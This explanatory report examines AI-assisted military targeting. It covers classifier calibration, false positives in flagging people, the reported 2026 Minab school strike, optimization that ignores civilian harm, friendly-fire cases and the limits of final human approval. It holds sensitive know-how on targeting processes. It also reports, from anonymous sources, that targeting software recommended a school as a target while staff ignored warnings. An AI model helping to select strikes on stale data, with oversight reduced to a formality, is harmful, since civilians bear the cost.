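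If the scores are calibrated, 50 objects scored as 80 percent tank and 10 percent school bus would include about 40 tanks, five school buses and five other things. If the remaining 20 percent were instead spread over trucks and artillery, the risk of a wrong label would be the same, but the risk of killing children would be much smaller. A staff could require an analyst to review any object that scores more than, say, 5 percent for a protected category, whatever its score as a target. This rule would add to the queue of detections, and an enemy who learned of it might try to make tanks look slightly like buses.

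The idea also depends on images that may not exist. Pfaff and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable data set may be beyond the resources available. In that case, they want commanders to account for the likelihood of illegitimate targets when judging the risk. The images would have to show buses like those in the country at war, seen from above, in different seasons and partly under trees. Schools would be harder to recognize, because a school may be an ordinary concrete block without the distinctive shape of a bus. Training on thousands of schools might teach a network to recognize playgrounds, but the network could not detect that a family is sheltering in an office or that an army has moved into the classrooms.

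### A building, a vehicle and a person

Suppose a target database lists a building as a barracks, but the army left three years ago and it is now a school. A classifier can correctly identify it as a large two-story building, and a missile can hit it exactly. But the database is wrong about the building's use, which has to satisfy Article 52 at the time of the attack. New images from a weekday morning might show children arriving, and a local map might give the school's name, both independently of the old entry. The same test applies if soldiers move into a working school. The school can then become a military objective, but staff need evidence that the soldiers are there now and still have to ask whether any children are inside.

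The passage of time is a bigger problem when the target is a vehicle. If a truck carrying a launcher drives away and a farmer parks a similar truck in its place, the old coordinates lead to the wrong vehicle. If the launcher stops beside a clinic, its identification and military value haven't changed, but different people are now nearby. Forces can notice either change only if someone is still watching the truck, and Article 57 requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

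The hardest case is a person whom software has flagged for a pattern of behavior. Apart from medics, chaplains, the wounded and those surrendering, members of an enemy's armed forces are generally lawful targets whatever they are doing. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Software might flag a man because he travels at night, changes phones often and visits a known fighter. He could be a fighter too, or he could be the fighter's brother or doctor. None of these habits amounts to taking part in hostilities.

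Fighters are also likely to be a small share of the population. In a city with a million adults, of whom 1,000 are fighters, software that detected 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would flag 900 fighters and 9,990 other people. Only about one flagged person in twelve would be a fighter. A second program that examined the same phone records would probably make many of the same mistakes, such as flagging fighters' brothers and doctors.

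The error rate of such a program is also hard to measure. Engineers can photograph a launcher and know that the label is correct, but the people labeled "fighter" in the training data may include some whom analysts only suspected. The program could then reproduce the analysts' suspicions and score well when tested against them. The labels could be checked against independent evidence, such as a sighting of the person carrying a weapon with an armed unit, or a captured list of the unit's members. Even a sighting of a civilian joining an attack may not justify a strike the next day, when he could be at home with his family. If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat him as one.

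## The Minab school strike as a test of target confirmation

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. US officials have told reporters that military records still listed the site as a military facility, which would make the strike a real case of the barracks that became a school. The Pentagon opened an investigation but had not released its findings by late November, according to O'Connor. The public evidence therefore consists of satellite images, videos, a UN inquiry and accounts from anonymous officials, which are the hardest to check.

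### The morning of the strike

US officials said the air strikes across Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time, according to Amnesty International (2026). The provincial governor said missiles hit the school at around 10:45, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Children were in class.

Satellite images taken afterwards show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 meters, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. One destroyed the school, another punched a hole in a roof and a third flattened a building. A video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting buildings nearby, with smoke already rising in the background. A single stray missile would not explain so many hits along one line, which suggest a planned attack on a whole compound with the school as one of the aim points.

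President Trump suggested on March 9 that Iran might have Tomahawks, but no US official offered evidence. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the United States was the only country firing Tomahawks in this war. On May 19 Admiral Cooper, the US commander, acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame in July, although one US official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

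The death tolls differ partly because people have used the number 168 for different groups. Iranian officials said 168 children had died, according to Reuters (2026). The UN human rights chief used 168 for pupils, teachers, staff and relatives together, according to The Standard's *UN demands justice after Iran school strike*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people. Somebody probably mistook a total for a count of children. In March, US news organizations reported at least 165 or at least 175 deaths.

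Some other counts are lower. Shalev reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, though the prosecutor's list of 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician adds up to 155. The UN's investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Their figure is probably the best because they weren't on either side of the war, but they could not enter Iran to check it.

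### How a school stayed on the books as a base

The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its site had once been part of the same complex. The Slop, an anonymous news site and so a weak source, cites satellite images reviewed by Reuters in reporting that the school had its own boundary walls and gates by mid-2015 and murals on the outside by 2018. If these dates are right, the military label had been wrong for about ten years.

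The Business Standard reported that the school had a website and had been visible online for years, so anyone who searched for it could have found it. The Pentagon declined to comment on this.

One reason nobody corrected the entry may be that few analysts were looking. Trump made Iran's navy a top target in the war, but the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies much of the military's intelligence on foreign forces, had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, according to The New York Times (2026). In the weeks before the war, staff reportedly added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets, and some of the intelligence was several years old, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which cites The Washington Post. These additions created a lot of checking at once. It is unclear whether the school was among them or had been on a list for years.

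### What officials have told reporters

By March 5, military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible, according to Reuters. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the Pentagon then began a formal investigation, which would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to the people who carried out the strike. On March 11, The New York Times reported preliminary findings that the strike resulted from a targeting mistake based on outdated data.

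Three sources later told CNN that the Pentagon's target-preparation software had displayed repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the internal review said the Maven Smart System had included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day. Bloomberg's sources also said that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the command's civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site.

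These reports agree that the data was out of date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because reporters at different outlets may have spoken to the same few officials, and people under investigation may prefer to blame a database or a program. Radio Zamaneh, a Persian-language broadcaster based in the Netherlands, lists what remained unexplained, including how the old data stayed on the target list and whether time pressure or a poor final review contributed.

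The investigation could answer these questions, but the Pentagon has been slow to publish it. The military delayed its own intelligence review of the strike, according to CNN reporting carried by The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Representative Jason Crow asked Defense Secretary Hegseth for a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections, which were held on November 3.

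### The dispute over AI

Four statements about AI's part in the strike appear to conflict. Bloomberg's sources say Maven recommended the site. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's language model, Claude, reportedly ran inside Maven at the time of the strike. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played, if any, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting and a person had made the final decision.

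All four could be true. If a database lists a school as an IRGC facility, software working as designed can recommend it as a target, and an officer can then approve the recommendation. Whether that is a software fault depends on what the software should have done with an old record. Palantir might reasonably say that its customer owns the data. A critic might reply that a program built to combine many sources should have checked the entry against a public website.

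Amodei's uncertainty is plausible too, since a supplier may have no access to records of how the military uses its model in secret operations. The New York Times reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other programs to identify points of interest. It also reported that investigators were examining whether any AI model or data-processing program was to blame. Central Command declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer asked about AI, because of the investigation. Petraeus gave his own assessment and did not claim to have seen the investigation's evidence.

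The word "recommended" could also mean several things. Maven may have picked out the site by itself. It may have ranked a list that people had drawn up years earlier, in which case the school might have been on a strike plan even without Maven. Or it may have moved an obscure entry near the top, where a busy staff was more likely to act on it. The system's logs could presumably show which of these happened, who opened the file, how long they looked at it and whether a warning was on the screen.

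*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who considers the strike an example of a familiar danger in semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison is loose, because Bloomberg described software that informed a human decision and did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

### The four questions applied

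The published accounts, if accurate, make it possible to apply the four questions of target confirmation to the school.

| Question | What the targeting staff reportedly had | What could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object what its label says? | A database label, "IRGC facility" | The murals, the separate gates, the website |
| Is it a lawful military objective? | A "yes" that followed from the label | Evidence of how people used the building |
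| Is the information still true? | Old data and unheeded warnings | A new image, or the date of the last observation |
| Who else is there? | No assessment by civilian-harm specialists | Video from any school morning |

The third and fourth questions seem to have gone unanswered. The staff's answers to the first two both came from one label, so they had only one piece of evidence. A picture of the roof would not have helped much, because a school and a barracks can look alike from above.

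Several people could have noticed the error. The intelligence staff who maintained the database could have corrected the entry at any time in about ten years. The officers who prepared the target could have searched for the address. Whoever saw the warnings could have ordered another review. The lawyers and the officer who approved the strike had less chance to notice, since their file presumably described a military site and gave them no reason to doubt it.

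Asking the fourth question could have saved the children even if everyone had still believed the label. A drone watching the site on a school morning would probably have shown them arriving. A strike at night would have hit an empty building. Even with a correct database, the staff would have faced a hard decision about the base next door, because a missile aimed at one of its buildings could still have hurt people in the school. Amnesty International has called on Iran to do what it can to move civilians away from military objectives.

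### The UN mission's finding

In a report dated September 14, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of three independent experts, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The experts described the school as clearly identifiable, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). They also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in a second strike on the same day as the Minab attack, in which missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in the town of Lamerd and killed 22 civilians.

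News outlets disagree about which crime the mission named. Shalev quotes the report as saying "launching an indiscriminate attack", and Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes nearly the same words from the mission's statement. EconoTimes instead quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack", but the first version has better support. In law, an indiscriminate attack is broadly one that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective, while the phrase in EconoTimes means aiming at something civilian.

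The argument for calling a precise missile strike indiscriminate appears to depend on recklessness. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission said US forces had acted recklessly before the strike. Amnesty had already argued that attacking without proper precautions, such as an effective warning to civilians, would amount to recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack. On this view, attackers who do not find out what a building is have not directed their attack at a military objective. CNN's account of ignored warnings, if true, would strengthen the argument because it would mean staff knew the information might be wrong.

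The mission's evidence has limits. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Council that the mission had interviewed 73 witnesses and studied satellite images, videos and photographs, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). But that work also covered the Iranian government's killing of protesters, and Hossain said more investigation was needed. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times without a reply. It could therefore establish what was visible at the school much better than what planners knew. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Lawyers were still debating the case in November, when *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) began a detailed analysis of whether the strike broke the law of war.

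### Four explanations

Reporters and critics have blamed stale data, cuts to civilian-harm staff, haste and reliance on AI. One way to compare these factors is to ask, for each, whether the missiles would still have hit the school without it.

Stale data is the best-supported explanation for the strike. If the school's database entry had been correct, the school would almost certainly not have been a target. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the use of outdated intelligence shows that US forces failed in their legal duty to take all feasible precautions. But any large database contains old entries, so stale data better explains how the error arose than why nobody caught it.

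The staff cuts help to explain that. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. At one hour for each of the opening day's 1,000 targets, ten people would have needed about 12 working days, and one person 125. A full team could therefore have reviewed the whole list, at least briefly, in the weeks before the war, and would have been looking for schools. It might still have missed this one. To find it, the team would have needed access to the list, the authority to question it and a source other than the database.

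Haste is a plausible cause but harder to separate from the others. CNN's sources said that staff skipped the new checks to save time, and hundreds of late additions to the lists would have put any staff under pressure. But Iran did not impose that pressure. The United States and Israel chose the date, and the building had stood there for more than a decade and could not move. Commanders may have wanted to hit as much as possible before Iran could react, but they could have left the doubtful sites for the second day.

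Reliance on AI has the weakest public evidence, which comes mainly from Bloomberg's anonymous sources, but they describe a plausible way it could have mattered. Maven cut the work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. When the work took hours, people may have handled each file and occasionally noticed something odd. If staff also assumed that the software had checked the records, they would have had less reason to check them themselves. They might then have trusted an old label more simply because it appeared in a new program.

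The explanations are compatible. The old entry created the danger, and the people and warnings that might have caught it were missing or ignored. AI may have made it easier to go ahead without them.

### Would a slower process have helped?

US forces have made this kind of mistake without AI. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that officers had used a flawed method to locate a Yugoslav military agency, and that the databases meant to prevent such errors lacked the embassy's current address. Several reviews missed the mistake because they relied on those databases.

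At Minab, ten minutes with a search engine, a current map or a new satellite image would probably have been enough to catch the error. More time would not have helped if the staff had spent it rereading the same entry. Extra time helps when people use it to get information that doesn't come from the original record.

A slower process might also have kept the school off the first day's list. Staff who could prepare only 300 targets might have chosen the most important ones, for which they probably had fresher intelligence. An old building in a minor compound might have waited weeks, and someone might have looked at it again in that time. This is speculation, but it is an argument against filling a target list just because software makes it possible.

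### What Central Command has changed

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and used AI more to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, a September 2026 news item based on Bloomberg's reporting. The command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity near targets and follow stricter rules for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorizes a strike.

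The public information may be the most useful addition. A school's website is independent of the military's database, so it can reveal an error there. A language model that only rereads the intelligence file cannot provide this independent check, although it might flag that the newest report is ten years old. Software is well suited to searching public information because it can look up thousands of addresses in several languages. But it will miss schools that have no website, and it may raise false alarms about buildings that soldiers have taken over.

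The new flags will help only if somebody has to act on them. If CNN's sources are right, the targeting software was already warning staff about old intelligence before the strike, but they carried on. A flag that blocks the strike until a named officer records a fresh check would be much harder to ignore than one a busy analyst can close. Central Command could show how well the changes work by publishing how many targets the new checks have removed.

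Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders still decide on strikes. They also say it cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases. The limit is sensible because a program that could rewrite those records might also erase correct ones. But an analyst who learns from Maven that a barracks is now a school still has to get the database entry changed. Until then, anyone who uses the database without Maven's new checks will still see the site listed as a barracks.

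## Validating the weapon or unit chosen for the strike

At Minab, the missiles seem to have hit the buildings planners chose, and the mistake was choosing one of them. A strike can also go wrong when the target is right. Suppose the truck beside the farmhouse is an enemy launcher, the information is current and an attack would be lawful. A 2,000-pound bomb could still kill the family indoors when a small missile would have spared them. A shell from a gun to the south might cross the path of a friendly helicopter, or the strike might hit a friendly patrol that has just stopped behind the barn.

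Asset validation checks that the chosen weapon, aircraft or unit suits the target and doesn't put civilians or friendly forces at unacceptable risk. Confirming the target isn't enough, because suitability and risk also depend on the weapon the staff choose.

### From the intended effect to the flight path

The staff begin with the effect they want. Destroying the launcher requires a hit, but a few near misses might be enough to keep its crew from firing for an hour. Lowrance and colleagues call this step "solution pairing". For a planned target, the staff can look up the effect in an attack guidance matrix, a table prepared in advance, but an unexpected launcher may not be in it.

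Next they ask whether the weapon can produce that effect. It has to reach the target, arrive in time and carry the right warhead. A missile guided to fixed coordinates will miss a truck that drives off during the flight.

To estimate civilian harm, planners combine the area in which the weapon is dangerous with the number of people likely to be inside it. Doubling the dangerous radius quadruples the area, so if people are spread evenly, about four times as many are at risk. Software can easily calculate the area, but it depends on the data it is given about who is there. If the file lists a school as a barracks, the program may estimate no civilian deaths, and nobody will see a reason to use a smaller weapon or strike at night.

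In the last two checks, staff look for risks to their own side by comparing the target's location with the positions of friendly troops, and the path of the shell or missile with the positions of aircraft in the area. A shell fired at a target 20 kilometers away climbs several kilometers, so it can endanger a helicopter far from both the gun and the target.

### The best shooter

Picking an asset for one target is fairly simple, but when there are several targets, each choice uses up an asset that another target may need. Lowrance and colleagues therefore treat the choice of "best shooter" as an optimization problem, in which a program searches possible plans for the one with the highest score.

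Suppose a staff has two assets, an aircraft with guided bombs and a battery of unguided rockets. It has two targets, the launcher beside the farmhouse and a command bunker in empty desert. Each asset can attack one target.

| Asset | Chance of destroying the launcher | Chance of destroying the bunker |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 90% | 80% |
| Rocket battery | 70% | 30% |

The aircraft is more likely than the rockets to destroy either target. An officer who chose a weapon for the launcher first would therefore send the aircraft there and leave the bunker to the rockets, which would destroy 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 targets on average. Sending the aircraft to the bunker and firing the rockets at the launcher would destroy 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5.

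A person can compare two plans, but there are 3.6 million ways to pair ten assets with ten targets. Standard algorithms can find the best one without trying them all and without machine learning. The problem gets harder when several weapons can share a target or when new targets keep appearing, but a computer will still usually find a better plan than a tired officer using a spreadsheet.

### What the score leaves out

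The program in this example maximizes the number of targets destroyed, so it recommends firing the rockets at the launcher. Now suppose someone estimates that unguided rockets landing around the farmhouse would kill two civilians on average, and a guided bomb would kill 0.2. Nobody lives near the bunker.

| Plan | Targets destroyed, on average | Civilian deaths, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft to launcher, rockets to bunker | 1.2 | 0.2 |
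| Aircraft to bunker, rockets to launcher | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The program will still recommend the second plan, because its objective, the formula it uses to score plans, doesn't include harm to civilians. It would recommend the same plan if the rockets were expected to kill 200 civilians. The formula also leaves out danger to the pilot unless someone adds it.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty, *w*, for each expected civilian death. The plans then score 1.2 − 0.2*w* and 1.5 − 2*w*, which are equal when *w* is one-sixth. With any larger penalty, the program switches to the first plan. Somebody therefore has to decide whether avoiding one civilian death is worth more than a sixth of a destroyed target. Most officers would presumably hate to write down such a number, but omitting the penalty has the same effect as setting it to zero.

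Another remedy is a ceiling, such as rejecting any pairing expected to kill more than one civilian. This rules out the rockets at the farmhouse, but the program would again ignore expected civilian deaths below the ceiling. It would choose a pairing with 0.9 expected deaths over one with 0.1 if the first were even slightly more likely to hit the target. That fits badly with Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. A program could combine the two remedies by setting a ceiling on expected deaths and penalizing those below it.

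Pfaff and colleagues describe the underlying conflict as one between defeating the enemy, sparing noncombatants and protecting one's own troops, where reducing the risk to one shifts risk to the other two. They argue that AI can reduce all three risks by making fire faster and more precise. The program can do this if it finds an option the staff overlooked, such as a nearby drone with a small guided missile. But if the only choices are the two plans in the table, more computing will not remove the conflict between them.

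Public descriptions of current software leave open whether it considers danger to civilians or friendly troops when comparing assets. The factors that CSIS lists for Maven, such as distance and fuel, don't measure that danger. The system may well account for it elsewhere, or staff may assess it separately. But an officer who sees an asset at the top of a ranking needs to know which factors the ranking includes.

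### Lines on the map

Armed forces have long protected their own side by drawing lines and zones on maps. Fire support coordination measures govern where units may fire. A no-fire area might surround a patrol or a religious site. Units can fire beyond a coordinated fire line without first asking the neighboring force. Airspace coordinating measures similarly protect aircraft, for example by reserving a corridor for helicopters at certain heights and times.

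The Army's artillery software, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, can check whether a fire mission violates any of these measures. Each zone is a shape with a position and a period when it applies, so the check is mostly geometry, which computers do well. The check also saves time, since a mission that stays clear of every zone should need less discussion.

But a no-fire area only shows where people planned to be. If a patrol leaves its area, the software may approve a shell that lands on the patrol, and it will keep blocking useful fire into the empty area. Lowrance and colleagues observed that leaders still ask the airspace managers, probably for this reason. Asking makes sense if the manager has just spoken to the helicopter crew, but it achieves much less if the manager reads the answer from the same screen.

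The War College paper proposes giving algorithms live positions for friendly air and ground forces, along with a three-dimensional map of the terrain. Fire could then depend less on zones drawn in advance. "Live" is a demanding condition, though. A vehicle driving at 30 kilometers an hour covers 500 meters in a minute, so a cautious program would have to calculate

distance to keep clear = weapon's danger radius + vehicle's top speed × age of the position report

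A weapon dangerous out to 300 meters requires a safe distance of 800 meters from the last known position if the position report is a minute old, and 5.3 kilometers if it is ten minutes old. A program that ignored the report's age would approve a strike 400 meters from that position in both cases. A jet at 900 kilometers an hour covers 15 kilometers in a minute, so even a short delay is serious.

### The controller's own coordinates

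Mistakes about friendly positions have cost many lives. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24 percent of US combat deaths, according to *Who Goes There*, an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress. Satellite navigation has since made it easier for troops to know where they are, but it has also introduced new sources of error.

On December 5, 2001, a US B-52 dropped a satellite-guided 2,000-pound bomb on a hilltop near Kandahar where American special forces had gathered with their Afghan allies. The bomb killed three Americans and nearly killed Hamid Karzai, whom a conference in Germany named Afghanistan's interim leader later that day. The Pentagon first reported six Afghan deaths, but local accounts put the number at about 25, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*.

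Defense officials told the newspaper that an Air Force controller on the ground was calling in a strike on Taliban fighters across a river when he changed the batteries in his GPS unit. The unit then automatically displayed its own location, and he radioed that position to the bomber without re-entering the target's coordinates. The officials spoke anonymously while the inquiry was still open, but Time's *The Curse of ‘Friendly Fire’* later gave much the same explanation.

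The Taliban fighters were a lawful target, and the bomb hit the coordinates it was given. Checks of the aircraft's range or the bomb's accuracy would have found nothing wrong. The GPS unit was also reporting the controller's position correctly. A program that compared the aim point with that position would have shown that the two matched and could have blocked the strike. A person could have made the same comparison, but would have had to remember to do it after two days of fighting.

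### When the friendly signal fails

Comparing positions is much less useful if the friendly ones are missing. The best-documented recent case comes from the Red Sea in December 2024, when the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 fighter returning to its aircraft carrier. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind another F/A-18.

The cruiser had two main electronic ways to recognize friendly aircraft. Link 16, a radio data network, shares positions among ships and planes. Identification friend or foe, or IFF, sends a coded signal to an aircraft and checks for the correct coded reply, as The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) explains. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply proves little because the aircraft could be an enemy or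 a friend with broken equipment.

Link 16 had gone down for about three hours earlier that night, and the IFF system had been failing intermittently. The sailors on watch didn't know IFF wasn't working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They also believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's systems showed the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthi forces.

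The Navy's investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong even on the information available, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command listed poor joint training and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. Still, a prominent warning that IFF had stopped working would have given the crew a reason to distrust the "unknown" label. The Navy later found that the fault affected other ships and has spent more than $55 million fixing the combat system's software.

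### Friendly fire in the war on Iran

Official sources have confirmed two incidents in the 2026 war in which US or allied forces shot down American fighters. Three F-15Es went down in Kuwait on the morning of March 2, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and reported that all six crew members survived.

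The cause is less clear. Press reports suggest that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired the missiles. A former US fighter pilot called this "perplexing" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, because a pilot should first request the IFF code and, without a friendly reply, identify the aircraft by sight. Binnie (2026) reports in *Iran conflict 2026* that Iranian pilots, who had an obvious interest in taking credit, later claimed on state television that their raid had caused the confusion.

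The second loss came on December 4, when an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and survived. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). People familiar with the incident said that the other aircraft was probably also an F-16, and that both were defending ships and US forces against Iranian missiles and drones (Gordon, 2026, *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says*). The full investigation continues.

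The Pentagon has announced that it will replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", according to Toropin (2026) in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. The new term is vaguer because it would also describe the Minab strike.

Both incidents show that experienced air forces still lose track of friendly aircraft when enemy drones are in the same airspace. Central Command has not publicly linked either incident to AI or to faulty position data, so they are not evidence that software failed or that better software would have helped.

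### Which checks suit a machine

Computers are better than people at comparing thousands of weapon-target pairings, working out whether a shell's path crosses a flight corridor, and checking every aim point against every known friendly position. They can repeat these checks seconds before firing, when a person would probably rely on the earlier answer. A force with this software should run it on every strike, including strikes people planned without AI.

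The advantage depends on having current positions for all nearby friendly forces, and on the program detecting when it lacks them. Each position should include the time of its last report. If a unit stops reporting or IFF fails, the program should widen the protected area or refuse to clear the strike until someone has contacted the unit. A program that treated an area as clear because no friendly forces appeared on the screen would repeat the *Gettysburg* crew's mistake much faster.

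People remain better placed to decide what effect the strike should have and how much weight to give civilian harm. They may also know things that no system has recorded, such as that a patrol's radio died an hour ago or that families have moved into the farmhouse. That knowledge helps only if they have time to share it. A large modern enemy army would try to jam the networks that carry friendly positions, so staff might have to do these checks themselves when they are busiest.

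## What a final human approval catches

Final approval comes after people and software have identified a target, picked a weapon and looked for friendly forces nearby. The approving officer may see the label "launcher, 84 percent", a recommended aircraft and a map showing no friendly forces. If the officer only reads this and clicks "approve", the approval records who authorized the strike but adds no information about the target.

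Confirming a target means checking it against evidence, and approving a strike means deciding that it should go ahead. An approval is evidence about the target only if the officer would probably have refused a false target. Suppose an officer approves 98 percent of real launchers and 95 percent of the objects that the software has mislabeled as launchers. An approval then raises the chance that the truck is a launcher from 84 percent to 84.4 percent. If the officer approved only 20 percent of the mislabeled objects, an approval would raise that chance to 96 percent.

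Approval has other uses, though none of them corrects a wrong label. Somebody has to answer for the strike. The officer may also know that a ceasefire starts in an hour, or may decide that one launcher isn't worth the danger to the farmhouse.

### What an approver needs

To catch an error, an approver needs time to look, information that doesn't come from the machine's summary, the skill to interpret it and the freedom to refuse. If one is missing, the others can be useless. An officer who sees only the machine's label can't check it, even with ten minutes to look. A second image won't help an officer who can't tell a launcher from a drilling rig.

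Bode and Watts (2021) drew up a similar list in *Meaning-less Human Control* after examining 28 air defense systems, which have automated parts of the decision to fire for decades. They argue that operators must understand how the system chooses targets, where it tends to fail, and the situation around them, and must be able to question the system's choices. In their view, automation has turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex" jobs. They consider rigorous training necessary but don't expect it to solve the problem.

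Freedom to refuse is easy to overlook because every approver formally has it. In practice, refusing may require a written explanation to an impatient commander, while approving takes one click. An officer who rejects a real launcher may also be blamed when it fires, whereas one who approves a false target can say that the software recommended it.

An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to respond. It argues that approval in those conditions may reassure the public but may also become "a ritual". It suggests that people can exercise judgment earlier, when a commander sets the area, the kinds of target, the confidence thresholds and the abort procedure. These limits can prevent many bad strikes, but a commander who sets them the day before can't know that a family will move into a farmhouse on the morning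 of the strike.

### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. The Navy's own inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, points to a problem other than crews trusting computers blindly, which the case is often cited as a warning about.

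The ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and sending a civilian transponder code. The crew came to believe it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending toward them and gaining speed. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

The error seems to have started when a sailor reported a military transponder code. The inquiry thought the code had probably come from another aircraft, on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. Another sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, which had taken off 27 minutes late. Once people in the ship's combat center had heard "F-14", some reported a falling altitude that wasn't in the data. Fogarty thought that, under stress, they had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they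 expected.

Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, while his ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. One officer said that the plane might be commercial. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had looked at the same aircraft and decided it was no threat.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, present the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice from a machine. They write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and that the crew rejected the result. This slightly overstates the case, because Aegis supplied measurements that people had to interpret. The large screens didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display. Rogers relied on a summary from his crew, much as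 an officer who approves a strike from a label on a screen relies on a summary from a machine.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Blind trust better describes what happened during the invasion of Iraq, when crews of Patriot, a US Army air defense missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the losses to a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in units that habitually went along with the automatic settings.

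On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet didn't answer the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, probably because its IFF equipment had failed. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen.

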